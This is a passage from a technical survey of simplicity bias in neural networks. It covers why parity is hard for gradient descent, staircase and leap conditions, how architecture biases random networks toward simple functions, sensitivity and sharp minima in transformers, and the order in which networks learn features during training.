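In *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, Shoshani and Shamir (2025) studied networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which can compute the parity of k bits with just k + 1 units. The weights start at values drawn from a normal distribution, and each step follows the exact gradient plus a small random perturbation. They proved that unless the network or the number of steps is exponentially large in k, the average of the output times the label, which would be 1 for a perfect network, almost certainly stays below e<sup>−k/18</sup>.

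A ReLU unit is active when a weighted sum of the bits is positive. If the weights are random, whether the unit is active has almost no correlation with a large parity. For a parity of k bits, the average squared correlation is below 6e<sup>−k/4</sup>, which is less than one in ten billion when k is 100. The gradients are therefore tiny, and the random perturbations determine how the weights change.

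MAJORITY, a vote with equal weights, is a rare exception. Its correlation with the product of all the bits is 3/8 for five bits and still 0.08 for 101. Shoshani and Shamir mention an earlier proof that gradient descent can begin to learn such parities if the starting weights are integers and the units have an unusual, bump-shaped response. The result for random weights therefore doesn't apply to every starting point.

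The theorem also applies only to parities much longer than those at which training starts to fail in practice. With 1,000 hidden units, 10,000 steps, and starting weights and perturbations of typical size 0.03, its conditions hold only for parities of about 1,300 bits or more. It is better evidence for why the gradients carry so little information than for the length at which parity becomes hard to learn. Kövér and colleagues have a separate explanation for transformers, based on sensitivity.

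### Staircases and leaps

A target can contain the same difficult product and still be easy to learn, if it also has simpler terms. For example, compare

x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>

with x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub> alone, where the three bits are again in unknown positions among n. Both functions depend on the same three bits and have degree 3.

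In the first function, x<sub>1</sub> correlates with the target by itself, so the network quickly finds it. Once the network responds to x<sub>1</sub>, the term x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> produces a clear gradient for the weights on x<sub>2</sub>, and the last term then does the same for x<sub>3</sub>. In the second function, no single bit or pair of bits correlates with the target, so the network has to find all three at once. The easier function has three Fourier products and the harder one has one, so ranking them by number of products would give the wrong order.

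Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022) turned this into a general condition in *The merged-staircase property*. A function has the property if we can order its products so that each introduces at most one new bit. For example, x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub> + x<sub>4</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>x<sub>4</sub> has it, because the last product introduces no new bits. But x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>3</sub>x<sub>4</sub> doesn't, because x<sub>3</sub>x<sub>4</sub> introduces two.

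They proved that very wide two-layer networks can learn a function from a number of examples proportional to n only if the function has this property. These networks can learn almost all functions with the property from that many examples, except some whose coefficients balance each other in special ways. By contrast, methods that only fit a weighted sum of fixed features need on the order of n³ examples for both of the functions compared above.

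The leap, which Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023) introduced in *SGD learning on neural networks*, extends this to harder functions. It is the largest number of new bits that a product adds, when the products are in the best possible order. They conjecture that a function with leap L takes about n<sup>L−1</sup> steps to learn, or about n steps if L is 1. For 100 bits, leaving out constants and logarithms, this gives:

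| Target | Leap | Steps |
|---|---|---|
| x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub> | 1 | 100 |
| x<sub>1</sub> + x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub> | 2 | 100 |
| x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub> | 3 | 10,000 |
| x<sub>1</sub>x<sub>2</sub>x<sub>3</sub>x<sub>4</sub> | 4 | 1,000,000 |

FIRST has a leap of 1, and so does the majority of five unknown bits, because its single-bit terms include all five. The parity of k bits has a leap of k. Unlike program length, the leap therefore ranks these functions by how easily small networks learn them.

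The conjecture concerns functions that depend on a few of many input bits. Abbe and colleagues proved a version of it for two-layer networks trained one layer at a time on some functions of normally distributed inputs.

### The information exponent

The leap is related to an older measure for continuous inputs, the information exponent. Suppose the inputs are independent, normally distributed numbers, and the target depends only on z, their component along one unknown direction. Hermite polynomials (z, z² − 1, z³ − 3z and so on) then take the place of products of bits. When we write the target as a weighted sum of these polynomials, the information exponent is the lowest degree above zero with a nonzero weight.

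The information exponent of z³ − 3z is 3, but that of z³ is 1, because z³ equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, and the term 3z reveals the direction immediately. Here z³ − 3z is like a parity, and adding 3z is like adding a simpler term to that parity. For a single Hermite polynomial, the leap equals the information exponent.

Both measures describe training that uses each example only once. In later theory, reusing examples can make some of these targets much easier to learn. After two steps on the same example, the weights depend on nonlinear functions of its label, such as the square or the cube. If the target is z³ − 3z, the label doesn't correlate with z, but the label's cube does, so the network can find the direction as easily as if the exponent were 1. The generative exponent, a revised measure, is therefore the lowest degree that any transformation of the label can reveal.

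This revision doesn't help with parity. A parity label has only two values, so any function of it is a constant plus a multiple of the label. Transforming the label therefore adds no new correlations. Reusing examples can still reduce how many a network needs. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that about n<sup>L/2</sup> examples are enough, and Barak and colleagues found that networks could learn sparse parities from far fewer than n<sup>k</sup> examples by training on them repeatedly.

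### Which assumptions matter

The theorems about parity and staircases apply under quite different conditions:

| Result | Inputs | Use of examples | Learner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient variance (Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues) | Uniform, for parities | Exact average | Any network with a gradient, random target |
| Statistical queries (Kearns) | Uniform, for parities | Averages with limited accuracy | Any method using such averages, random target |
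| Learning sparse parity (Barak and colleagues) | Uniform | New, very large batches | One hidden layer, starting weights of ±1 |
| Failure on a fixed parity (Shoshani and Shamir) | Uniform | Exact average | One hidden ReLU layer, normally distributed starting weights, random perturbations |
| Merged staircase (Abbe and colleagues) | Uniform | Single pass | Very wide two-layer network, small steps or large batches |
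| Leap, proved part (Abbe and colleagues) | Normally distributed | Single pass | Two-layer network, one layer trained at a time |

The assumption of uniform inputs is probably the least realistic for natural data. If ones are more common than zeros, even a single relevant bit can correlate with the parity, and a partly correct guess does better than chance.

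## How does the architecture decide which functions are easy?

The gradient argument for parity applies to every network that learns by gradient descent. But architectures differ greatly in which functions they learn easily, and part of this difference exists before training begins.

### Random weights usually give simple functions

Each setting of a network's weights computes one function. Many settings compute the same function, and some functions have far more settings than others. Researchers study this map from weights to functions by drawing random weights and recording which functions the network computes.

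The smallest example is a single unit with two input bits, written as +1 and −1. It outputs 1 if w<sub>1</sub>x<sub>1</sub> + w<sub>2</sub>x<sub>2</sub> + b is positive, and 0 otherwise. Two bits form four strings, so there are 16 possible functions. If w<sub>1</sub>, w<sub>2</sub> and b come from the same normal distribution, geometry gives the exact probabilities:

| Function | How many there are | Probability of each |
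|---|---|---|
| Always 0, or always 1 | 2 | 10.8% |
| One of the bits (such as FIRST), or its opposite | 4 | 10.8% |
| AND, OR and their variants with negated bits | 8 | 4.4% |
| PARITY and its opposite | 2 | 0% |

The unit copies or inverts the first bit whenever w<sub>1</sub> is larger in size than w<sub>2</sub> and b combined. It computes AND only when none of the three numbers outweighs the other two combined and all three have the right signs, so fewer settings qualify. PARITY has zero probability because a single unit can't express it.

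Larger networks show the same kind of imbalance among the functions they can express. Valle-Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, gave random weights to a network with seven input bits and two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units. Seven bits form 128 strings, so there are 2<sup>128</sup> possible functions, or about 3.4 × 10<sup>38</sup>. Some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not happen even in billions of draws if all functions were equally likely. The output tables of these repeated functions were highly compressible.

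*Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2025) argues that this bias roughly cancels the greater number of complex functions. About 2<sup>K</sup> functions have a shortest description of K bits. If a random network computes each of them with probability of about 2<sup>−K</sup>, the million or so functions with K = 20 are together about as likely as the thousand or so with K = 10. Without the bias, nearly all random networks would compute functions whose outputs look random.

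In experiments, the bias towards simple functions also affected how well networks generalised after training. With tanh units, which produce a smooth step from −1 to 1, larger random initial weights weaken this bias, and networks initialised this way generalised worse when the target was simple. Combining each function's probability under random weights with how well it fitted the data accurately predicted which functions stochastic gradient descent found.

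### Which components matter

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues found in *Neural Redshift* (2024) that not all neural networks are biased toward simple functions. They gave random weights to small networks. Each network had two inputs and one output, so they could draw its function as a greyscale picture. They scored each picture on its average frequency, the order of the polynomials needed to describe it, and how well it compressed. The three scores agreed closely.

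ReLU networks almost always produced smooth, simple pictures, regardless of depth or weight size. With tanh, sine or bell-shaped units, the pictures became much more complex as depth and weight size increased. A ReLU unit's output doubles when its input doubles, so larger weights mainly stretch the function without making it more jagged. A tanh unit with large weights produces a steep step, and several layers of these steps produce intricate patterns.

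| Towards simple functions | Little effect | Towards complex functions |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU and similar units | Number of units per layer | Tanh, sine and bell-shaped units |
| Small weights | Size of the biases | Large weights |
| Layer normalisation | | More layers |
| Residual connections | | Multiplying signals together |

Layer normalisation rescales the numbers at each layer to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Residual connections add a layer's input to its output. Both favour simple functions. Transformers use both, but their attention layers also multiply signals together, which favours more complex functions. To see the overall effect, Teney and colleagues generated 1,000 sequences of 100 tokens from untrained copies of GPT-2, each with new random weights. The sequences were fairly compressible. Replacing the standard units with ReLU made them simpler, and using tanh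 or sine units made them more complex.

The researchers also removed the bias by building a network that adds up sine waves, with every frequency equally likely. With random weights, its functions look like white noise. Gradient descent can train the network, but it is practically useless because nothing in it favors one way of filling the gaps between training examples over another.

The same choices affect trained networks. In one task, the inputs were lists of integers from 0 to 15, and the label depended on the remainder after dividing their sum by 10, 7 or 4. With a smaller divisor, the label changes more often as the sum increases, so the target has a higher frequency. ReLU networks generalised only when the divisor was 10, although they fitted the training data perfectly for the other two. Some networks with other units learned all three versions after the researchers tuned a constant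 that multiplied each unit's input. For bell-shaped units, the best constant increased with the frequency of the target.

A year later, in the follow-up *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, Teney, Jiang and colleagues learned the shape of a unit's response from data. They described the shape by about 50 adjustable points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network with a fixed shape, and an outer loop adjusted the shape to improve accuracy on held-out data. They then trained new networks with the resulting shape.

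For classifying images, the learned activation functions were barely better than ReLU. When the search started from ReLU, it ended close to GELU, a smoothed ReLU that was already widely used. But when the same networks had to predict the class as a number, such as 7 for an image of a seven, the learned activation functions were clearly better, and the trained networks computed more complex functions.

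Learned shapes also helped on 16 tabular datasets, where ReLU networks generally did worse than decision trees and the new shapes closed the gap. They helped little with images, which is the most informative result because tuning the units to a dataset might be expected to help everywhere. Teney and colleagues suggest that similar images usually have the same label, whereas a small change in a table, such as moving to the next day of the week, can change the answer abruptly. On algorithmic tasks, the learned shapes could eliminate grokking, a long delay between fitting the training data and getting new examples right.

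### Does the starting bias survive training?

Gradient descent may erase any bias that a random network has, because training moves the weights far from their initial values.

Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026), in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?*, tested this for the size of the starting weights. They trained a nine-layer image classifier on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, with starting scales from 0.1 to 2.5. With plain gradient descent at a low learning rate and batches of 128, the network reached over 99.5% accuracy on the training images at every scale, but accuracy on new images fell from 85.0% at the smallest scale to 58.6% at the largest. Training for 5,000 passes through the data instead of 300 made almost no difference.

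The initial size of the weights affected accuracy much less under other, standard training methods. With Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately, and two other modern optimisers, the spread in accuracy was only four to five percentage points. A well-tuned version of ordinary gradient descent, with a higher learning rate and a penalty on large weights, reduced the spread to zero and reached 94.2% accuracy.

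This doesn't show that the preference for simple functions disappears during training, because the networks compared all had the same architecture, and the map from weights to functions applies throughout training, wherever the weights started. Teney and colleagues tested this more directly by starting from weights that computed a complex function, in an architecture biased towards simple ones, and found that training didn't end in a complex solution.

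Chiang and colleagues found that networks can generalise without gradient descent if one draws random weights until some fit the training data. Teney and colleagues report that this works with different loss functions, but not with their sum of sine waves. The architecture can therefore be enough to produce generalisation on small problems, although these results don't show how much gradient descent adds on large ones.

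Compressibility and frequency are defined without reference to networks, which answers a second objection, that the argument is circular. It would be circular if "simple" just meant "common among random networks". Both measures do depend on how the inputs are encoded, as every measure of this kind does.

It is also circular, though less obviously, to conclude that a dataset needs complex functions because networks biased toward them do well on it. The remainder task avoids this problem because the divisor fixes the frequency in advance, but the tabular results are more open to the objection. Even in the remainder task, complexity can't be the whole explanation, because some types of unit failed at every setting of the constant.

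### Why sensitive functions need sharp minima

Transformers have particular difficulty with sensitive functions because each attention head computes a weighted average over positions. If a head gives equal weight to 100 bits, flipping one changes the average by only 0.01, but the output of PARITY has to switch between 0 and 1. FIRST doesn't have this problem because the head can attend to the first position alone.

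To compute PARITY, a transformer has to amplify tiny differences. Layer normalisation can do this because it divides by the standard deviation. If the numbers at some layer have a standard deviation of 0.01, layer normalisation makes their differences 100 times larger. But if a slight change in the weights raises the standard deviation to 0.1, the differences become only 10 times larger, and the transformer may give the wrong answer.

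Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, turned this into a theorem about sharpness. They define sharpness as the mean squared change in the output when a random vector of a fixed small length is added to the weights. For a transformer with outputs of +1 and −1, whose width is more than 12 times its number of layers, they proved that on very long inputs

sharpness ≥ (average sensitivity) / (input length) − a term that shrinks exponentially with width.

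This holds however small the change in the weights is, as long as the inputs are long enough. For PARITY the ratio is 1 at every length. A network that always answered 0, halfway between the two labels, would also have a mean squared error of 1, so a tiny random change makes a transformer that computes PARITY no better than that on sufficiently long strings. The ratio is 1/n for FIRST and about 0.8/√n for MAJORITY. Both tend to zero as n grows, so the theorem doesn't require sharp minima for these functions.

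It also explains why a transformer that has learned PARITY on short strings tends to fail on longer ones. Even if its weights are close to a solution that is perfect for all lengths, the small difference will make it fail once the strings are long enough.

The experiments used input lengths from 4 to 30, with ten runs for each function and length. Sharpness rose steadily with length for PARITY, but for FIRST and MAJORITY it was orders of magnitude lower and hardly rose. During training on 25-bit PARITY, sharpness rose sharply when the loss fell to zero. Hahn and Rofin discarded the runs that didn't converge, so these results apply only to the solutions that training reached and don't measure how often it reached them.

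They also checked whether the effect influences what transformers learn from incomplete data. They trained transformers on random functions of 10 bits, using 128, 256 or 512 of the 1,024 possible strings. On average, the function a transformer learned was less sensitive than the true one. They then trained new transformers on the complete table of each function, and the learned function had the flatter minimum, as we would expect if training tends to end in flat regions.

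Intermediate steps remove the problem, because the sensitivity of each step in a running parity doesn't grow with the length of the string. Sharpness stayed low even on strings of about 300 bits.

The theorem applies to very long inputs and to transformers in which every position can attend to every other, whereas most language models let a position attend only to earlier ones. It describes the shape of the loss, not the path that training takes. A sharp minimum may be hard to find, but the theorem doesn't prove that gradient descent misses it.

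### How much of weight space computes a function

Kövér and colleagues ask instead what share of all weight settings computes a given function. The answer depends on how many strings have a sensitivity of 0. They proved that a transformer with random weights, of width D and with L layers, almost surely has at least

N<sup>(D − 1)/(2L) − 5</sup>

such strings among the inputs of N bits, for every sufficiently large N. Functions with fewer than this occupy zero volume in weight space.

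PARITY and FIRST have no such strings, so the theorem rules out both, although FIRST has a low average sensitivity. For MAJORITY on 100 bits, 84% of strings are far enough from a tie that no single flip changes the output, so the theorem doesn't rule it out. The theorem doesn't prove that MAJORITY has a positive volume either, but Kövér and colleagues conjecture that it does, based on how reliably their networks learned it.

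All of this concerns inputs of unbounded length. For a width of 512 and six layers, the formula gives about N<sup>37.6</sup>. This is larger than the number of N-bit strings until N reaches about 310, so the bound can't hold for the 100-bit strings in the experiments. The theorem also rules out sparse parities, which small transformers can learn at practical lengths.

The contrast between PARITY and MAJORITY also depends on the theorem's assumption that layer normalisation has no added constant to prevent division by zero. In practice, it includes a small positive constant, which limits the amplification, and the influence of one bit shrinks in proportion to 1/N. Kövér and colleagues show that no transformer can then compute any non-constant function, including MAJORITY, with a fixed margin of confidence at all lengths.

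Their measurements at 100 bits are more relevant to real networks. For each of four ways of choosing random weights, they drew 500 transformers, and the vast majority of strings had a sensitivity of 0 or close to it. Most functions don't behave this way. If coin tosses decide every output, a string has sensitivity 0 only if all N of its neighbours match it, which has a probability of 1/2<sup>N</sup>. There are 2<sup>N</sup> strings, so such a function has about one string with sensitivity 0 on average.

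A function whose weights occupy zero volume is unlearnable for a Bayesian learner, but gradient descent may still learn it, because it can reach weights that random draws would almost never hit. The same caveat applies to the local learning coefficient.

### Transformers that do compute PARITY

Kozachinskiy and colleagues used average sensitivity to prove that a one-layer transformer can't compute PARITY. The average sensitivity of a one-layer transformer grows at most like √n, up to logarithmic factors. MAJORITY's grows at that rate, but PARITY's is n, which exceeds the bound.

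Their four-layer design gets around the problem with a trick:

1. The first layer sorts the bits into a fixed number of groups, so that each group has few ones compared with the length of the string.
2. For each group, the next layers use attention to work out how many ones there are.
3. A head then attends to the position with that number, and reads from its positional encoding whether the number is odd or even. (The positional encoding is the set of numbers that tells a transformer where each symbol stands.) With three ones, for example, it looks at the third position and finds "odd".
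4. The last layer combines the results for all the groups.

The design doesn't use layer normalisation, so it has to get its amplification from its positional encodings, which include the tenth power of the position (10<sup>20</sup> at position 100). This fits Hahn and Rofin's proof that a highly sensitive transformer needs either large parameters and encodings or strong amplification by layer normalisation. Their theorem on sharp minima doesn't apply here because it assumes that the encodings stay bounded. The usual sine and cosine encodings never exceed 1, so a standard transformer couldn't get its amplification this way.

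### Transformers and LSTMs with noisy inputs

A recurrent network reads a string one symbol at a time and updates an internal memory. It can compute PARITY by remembering a single bit and flipping it at every 1. Hahn and Rofin note that recurrent networks easily learn PARITY and extend it to longer strings, so transformers' difficulty with it comes partly from their architecture.

On sparse functions, recurrent networks lose this advantage. *Trapped by simplicity* compares transformers with LSTMs, a common type of recurrent network, when the training inputs contain errors. The researchers computed each label from the correct string, then flipped each input bit with a fixed probability. They trained the networks on these corrupted strings and tested them on clean ones to see whether the networks had learned the true function.

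Researchers trained 300 transformers and 300 LSTMs at each noise level to compute the majority of 3 or 5 unknown bits among 20 to 50, using 2,000 examples. Without noise, both types learned the task reliably. With modest noise, the median transformer beat the best LSTM and came close to the highest possible accuracy. When the task was the parity of 4 unknown bits among 20, the two types succeeded about equally often without noise. With noise, some transformers still succeeded, but almost no LSTMs did.

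These functions are unusually favourable because the best guess from a damaged string is the function's value on that string. For other functions, the best guess can differ. Suppose the label is 1 if at least two of four bits are ones, and 32% of bits are flipped. If the damaged string is 1000, the original string probably had more ones, and the label is 1 with probability 54%. The best strategy is therefore to answer 0 only for 0000. This rule is simpler than the true one, with an average sensitivity of 0.5 instead of 1.5. When the researchers trained transformers and LSTMs on this function, with the four bits hidden among 30, the transformers' lead almost disappeared.

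Noise usually simplifies the best strategy. A random function of n bits has an average sensitivity of n/2. By the paper's formula for long strings, the best strategy has an average sensitivity of 0.34n when noise flips 20% of the bits. In 3,200 experiments with random functions of a few bits, transformers predicted the labels of noisy strings almost as well as possible, but usually failed to learn the true function.

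This alone doesn't prove that simplicity bias is the cause, because the true function also predicts the noisy data less accurately. The researchers therefore looked for a case where the two rules were almost equally accurate. They chose a target that depends on 8 of 14 bits and is 1 when exactly three or four of the eight are ones. With 20% of bits flipped, the most accurate rule also outputs 1 when there are two ones. By direct calculation, this rule is right only about 0.4 percentage points more often than the target on noisy strings, but its average sensitivity is 2.6, compared with the target's 3.5.

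Transformers learned the simpler rule instead of the target function. LSTMs also failed to learn the target, but because they overfitted. When the researchers added a term to the loss that penalised low sensitivity, some transformers learned the target. This is good evidence that the bias toward low sensitivity had prevented them from learning it, though the penalty worked only within a narrow range of strengths. Even with the penalty, transformers failed to learn the majority of four bits, where the simpler rule is considerably more accurate on noisy data.

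### Transformers and multilayer perceptrons

Paren compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons. Each feature was the parity of half the bits in a block, at unknown positions. A longer block made the feature less available, because half the bits can be chosen in 48,620 ways from a block of 18, compared with 70 ways from a block of 8. To make a feature less predictive, Paren gave some examples the wrong label instead of damaging the inputs. Paren could therefore vary availability and predictiveness independently, and put several such features into one dataset.

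The transformers were more robust to wrong labels and overfitted less. But they had trouble with long blocks, even when the feature was highly predictive and data was plentiful. Noise affected the perceptrons more, but they kept improving on long blocks as the data grew. Paren concludes that transformers have the stronger simplicity bias. Transformers also trained more slowly on larger datasets, which explains part of the difference.

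Both types of network had three layers, but at the same width setting the transformer had about 35 times as many weights. Paren argues that no single way of matching them would be fair, since networks with equal numbers of weights can still differ in computation, memory and running time. The sizes were chosen so that both types would succeed on some block lengths and fail on others. Comparing the longest blocks each type can handle is therefore not meaningful, but comparing how they respond to noise and to more data may be.

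Even those trends could have another cause. The transformers were trained at a third of the perceptrons' learning rate, with a penalty on large weights and with dropout, which randomly switches off a tenth of the units at each step. The perceptrons had neither the penalty nor dropout. Both are standard ways to prevent overfitting, so some of the transformers' resistance to noise may come from how they were trained. Theory doesn't clearly favour perceptrons on parity either. Paren cites a 2025 proof by Han and Ghoshdastidar that a single attention head can efficiently find the relevant positions in a case where a comparable perceptron can't.

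## In what order does a network learn features during training?

In deep linear networks, researchers can calculate the order in which features appear, which depends on how strongly each pattern in the input correlates with the correct output. In most other networks, they can only observe the order.

### Deep linear networks

A linear network has no nonlinear functions between its layers, so it can only multiply its inputs by weights and add up the results. Extra layers don't let it compute anything new, but they change how it learns. *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli, 2013) works out this learning process for a linear network with one hidden layer.

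The relation between inputs and outputs splits into directions. Each direction pairs one pattern in the inputs with one pattern in the outputs, and its strength s measures how strongly the two correlate. For example, suppose the inputs x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub> are uncorrelated, with a variance of 1, and the correct outputs are 4x<sub>1</sub> and x<sub>2</sub>. These data have two directions, with strengths 4 and 1.

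To learn a direction, the network needs a weight a from the input to the hidden layer and a weight b from there to the output. Together they multiply the input by u = ab, so training has to raise u from almost zero to s. Gradient descent changes a at the rate b(s − ab) and b at the rate a(s − ab). If a and b start out equal, this gives

rate of change of u = 2u(s − u).

Growth is slow at first because u is tiny, and slow again at the end because s − u is tiny, so the learning curve is S-shaped. The time needed to reach half the full strength from a small starting value u<sub>0</sub> is

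(1 / 2s) × ln((s − u<sub>0</sub>) / u<sub>0</sub>),

which is roughly inversely proportional to s. If u<sub>0</sub> is one millionth, the stronger direction gets there at time 1.9 and the weaker one at 6.9. (The learning rate determines how many steps make up one unit of time.) The ratio is 3.6 and not exactly 4 because s also appears inside the logarithm.

| Time | Strength 4: share learned | Strength 1: share learned | Squared error |
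|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 17.0 |
| 1 | 0% | 0% | 17.0 |
| 2 | 69% | 0% | 2.5 |
| 3 | 100% | 0% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 100% | 2% | 1.0 |
| 7 | 100% | 55% | 0.2 |
| 9 | 100% | 98% | 0.0 |

How often an input pattern occurs affects this order, but complexity doesn't, because every direction needs just one hidden unit. By the same equations, a pattern that appears in four times as many examples produces a gradient four times as large, so the network learns it about four times as fast.

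Saxe and colleagues also trained a network with tanh units to output 1,000 properties of each of 32 items, using data they generated from a branching tree. They found that its learning curves were close to the calculated ones, but warn that this agreement probably depends on the task.

### Plateaus and sudden drops

In the table, the error hardly changes between times 3 and 5. The network is then near a saddle, a point where the gradient is zero but some changes to the weights would still reduce the error. At this saddle, the network would have learned the strong direction perfectly and the weak one not at all. Training has saddle-to-saddle dynamics when it passes from one saddle to the next, with a plateau near each and a sudden drop in error in between.

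Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, extended this account to ReLU, convolutional and attention-based networks. Their measure of simplicity is the smallest number of units that can express the solution, where a unit is a hidden unit, a convolutional detector or an attention head. The argument has three steps:

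1. A point with zero gradient in a small network also exists in any larger network of the same type. For example, a new unit with all its weights at zero changes neither the output nor the gradient of the other weights.
2. Two units with equal weights receive equal gradients, so they stay equal. A network with such duplicates behaves like a smaller network for as long as they last.
3. As training leaves a saddle, one direction or one unit often grows much faster than the rest. The network then behaves as if it had just one more unit, until it comes close to the next saddle.

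The cause of the unequal growth in step 3 depends on the architecture. In linear networks, the directions differ in strength. In a simplified form of attention, the heads start with different weights, and each head grows faster the larger it already is. For example, if two weights start at 0.02 and 0.01 and each grows at a rate equal to its own square, the second is still below 0.02 when the first reaches 1.

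Simulations confirmed two predictions based on this difference. Making all the directions equally strong removed every plateau except the first in linear networks, but only shortened the plateaus in attention networks. Adding units shortened the plateaus in attention networks but had little effect on them in linear networks.

Large random starting weights generally remove the stages, and two-layer tanh networks probably don't follow this pattern even when their starting weights are small. Zhang and colleagues analysed the dynamics only for two-layer networks, although many deeper networks behaved similarly in simulations. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025) proved that when the weights of a deep ReLU network first grow away from small starting values, one direction dominates the weights in the deeper layers. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron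 Pursuit* (2025) describes what happens after this first stage in deeper networks as an open problem.

The relevant weights can grow steadily during a plateau, as they do with sparse parity, so a plateau doesn't always mean that training has stalled. Complexity may also stop rising before training ends. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) proves that as the loss approaches zero, a few units can come to dominate a two-layer network's behaviour.

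### Linear functions first

*SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity* (Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues, 2019) compares image-classifying networks during training with the best linear classifier for the same task. It measures how much information a network's predictions give about the label beyond what the linear classifier's predictions already give. If they add none, the linear classifier explains all of the network's success.

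In one task, the network had to classify photographs from CIFAR-10 as belonging to either the first five classes or the last five. When the network first matched the accuracy of a linear classifier, the linear classifier explained 80% of the network's performance. Any two classifiers that are often right will overlap to some extent, but the figure for a random classifier of equal accuracy was only 31%, so the early network had learned something specifically linear.

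The overlap lasted even when training continued until the network fitted every example, so the network had added to its linear solution without losing it. The measure only compares predictions on the data, so the network's decision boundary may still have been complicated from the start.

### Low frequencies first

A function has a high frequency if its output oscillates rapidly as the input changes. In *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks*, Rahaman, Baratin and colleagues (2018) trained a six-layer ReLU network on 200 evenly spaced samples of a sum of ten sine waves, with frequencies from 5 to 50. The network learned the low-frequency waves first and the high-frequency waves last, even when the highest-frequency wave had ten times the amplitude of the lowest-frequency wave.

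Neural networks tend to learn low frequencies before high ones, even when the high ones are stronger. This is called spectral bias, and it differs from deep linear networks, which always learn the stronger component first. Rahaman and colleagues also found that small random changes to the trained weights damaged the high frequencies most, so these seem to need more precise weights. When they added high-frequency noise to the labels of handwritten digits, the network fitted the true labels after about 200 steps, well before it fitted the noise.

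*The Convergence Rate of Neural Networks for Learned Functions of Different Frequencies* (2019) calculates that in very wide, shallow networks, learning time grows with the square of the frequency. A wave with a frequency of 50 would take 100 times as long to learn as one with a frequency of 5. The rule depends on the architecture, though. A two-layer network whose units have no adjustable constant added to their inputs can't learn some low frequencies, such as 3.

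*Spectral Bias in Practice* (Fridovich-Keil, Gontijo-Lopes and Roelofs, 2021) found the same bias in modern image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) found an exception when it compared learning speeds across many mappings, counting a mapping as simpler if similar inputs have similar outputs. Simpler mappings were faster to learn in most settings, but the order was reversed in a ResNet trained on images with Adam, so the optimiser can matter as much as the function.

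### Averages before correlations

Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, asked which statistics of the data a network uses at each stage of training. The simplest statistic is the average image of each class. Covariances are the next simplest and describe how pairs of pixels vary together within a class. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels at once.

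They used three artificial copies of CIFAR-10. The first had the correct averages and covariances for each class but no further structure, so its images were coloured blurs. The other two came from image generators and were increasingly realistic. They then trained identical copies of ResNet18 on each dataset and tested them all on real photographs:

| Training data | Steps during which accuracy matched training on real photographs |
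|---|---|
| Correct averages and covariances only | about 50 |
| Images from a simpler generator | about 1,000 |
| Images from a better generator | about 2,000 |

For the first 50 steps, the network therefore learned nothing useful from real photographs that it couldn't have learned from blurs. A ResNet18 pretrained on ImageNet learned in the same order, so this order doesn't require small random starting weights, unlike saddle-to-saddle dynamics, which usually does.

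Equal accuracy is only indirect evidence about what a network uses. Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, therefore trained networks on real photographs and tested them on altered ones. For example, they might adjust a photograph of a truck until its pixel averages and covariances matched those of birds. After about 1,000 training steps, one type of network assigned over 40% of such images to the class whose statistics they matched, compared with 10% for guessing. Many of the altered images would still have looked like the original object to a person. The effect faded later in training and varied little with network size.

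This distributional simplicity bias concerns the data, whereas the other two regularities concern the function the network computes. Refinetti and colleagues distinguished the two by training a single unit, whose decision boundary is always a straight line. The boundary stayed straight throughout training, but its angle depended first on the class averages, then also on the covariances, and finally on higher-order statistics.

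PARITY comes last by any of these standards. On five bits, strings labeled 1 and strings labeled 0 have the same averages, covariances, and third- and fourth-order statistics. They differ only when all five bits are taken together. For FIRST and MAJORITY, the two groups already differ in their averages.

### Language models

In text, the counterparts of these statistics are the frequencies of single tokens, then of pairs of neighbouring tokens, then of triples. Belrose and colleagues proved this correspondence and tested it on Pythia models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. They generated nonsense text that matched real text only in its frequencies of single tokens or of pairs, and measured how well each model predicted it at different points in training.

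The models' accuracy on both kinds of text first peaked between steps 64 and 256, with the single-token text peaking before the token-pair text. It then fell until about step 1,000, as the models' predictions shifted toward real language. Later the larger models improved again, apparently because they had learned to pick up the statistics of the text in their context.

Two studies from 2025, described in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026), support this order. Michaelov and colleagues found that predictions first follow the frequencies of single words, then of word pairs, then of triples, in language models of different sizes and architectures. Chang and Bergen found that a part of the network that predicts the next word from the current one alone forms early in training.

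Networks learn richer structure later, and sometimes suddenly. Chen and colleagues found that language models abruptly developed an internal representation of syntax, and that a jump in grammatical ability followed. By changing when the representation developed, the researchers confirmed that it caused the jump. A language model's overall loss usually falls smoothly, but Kangaslahti and colleagues (2026) found that this average can hide sudden improvements in particular skills, which become visible when the loss is split by type of example.

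### Simple, or just common?

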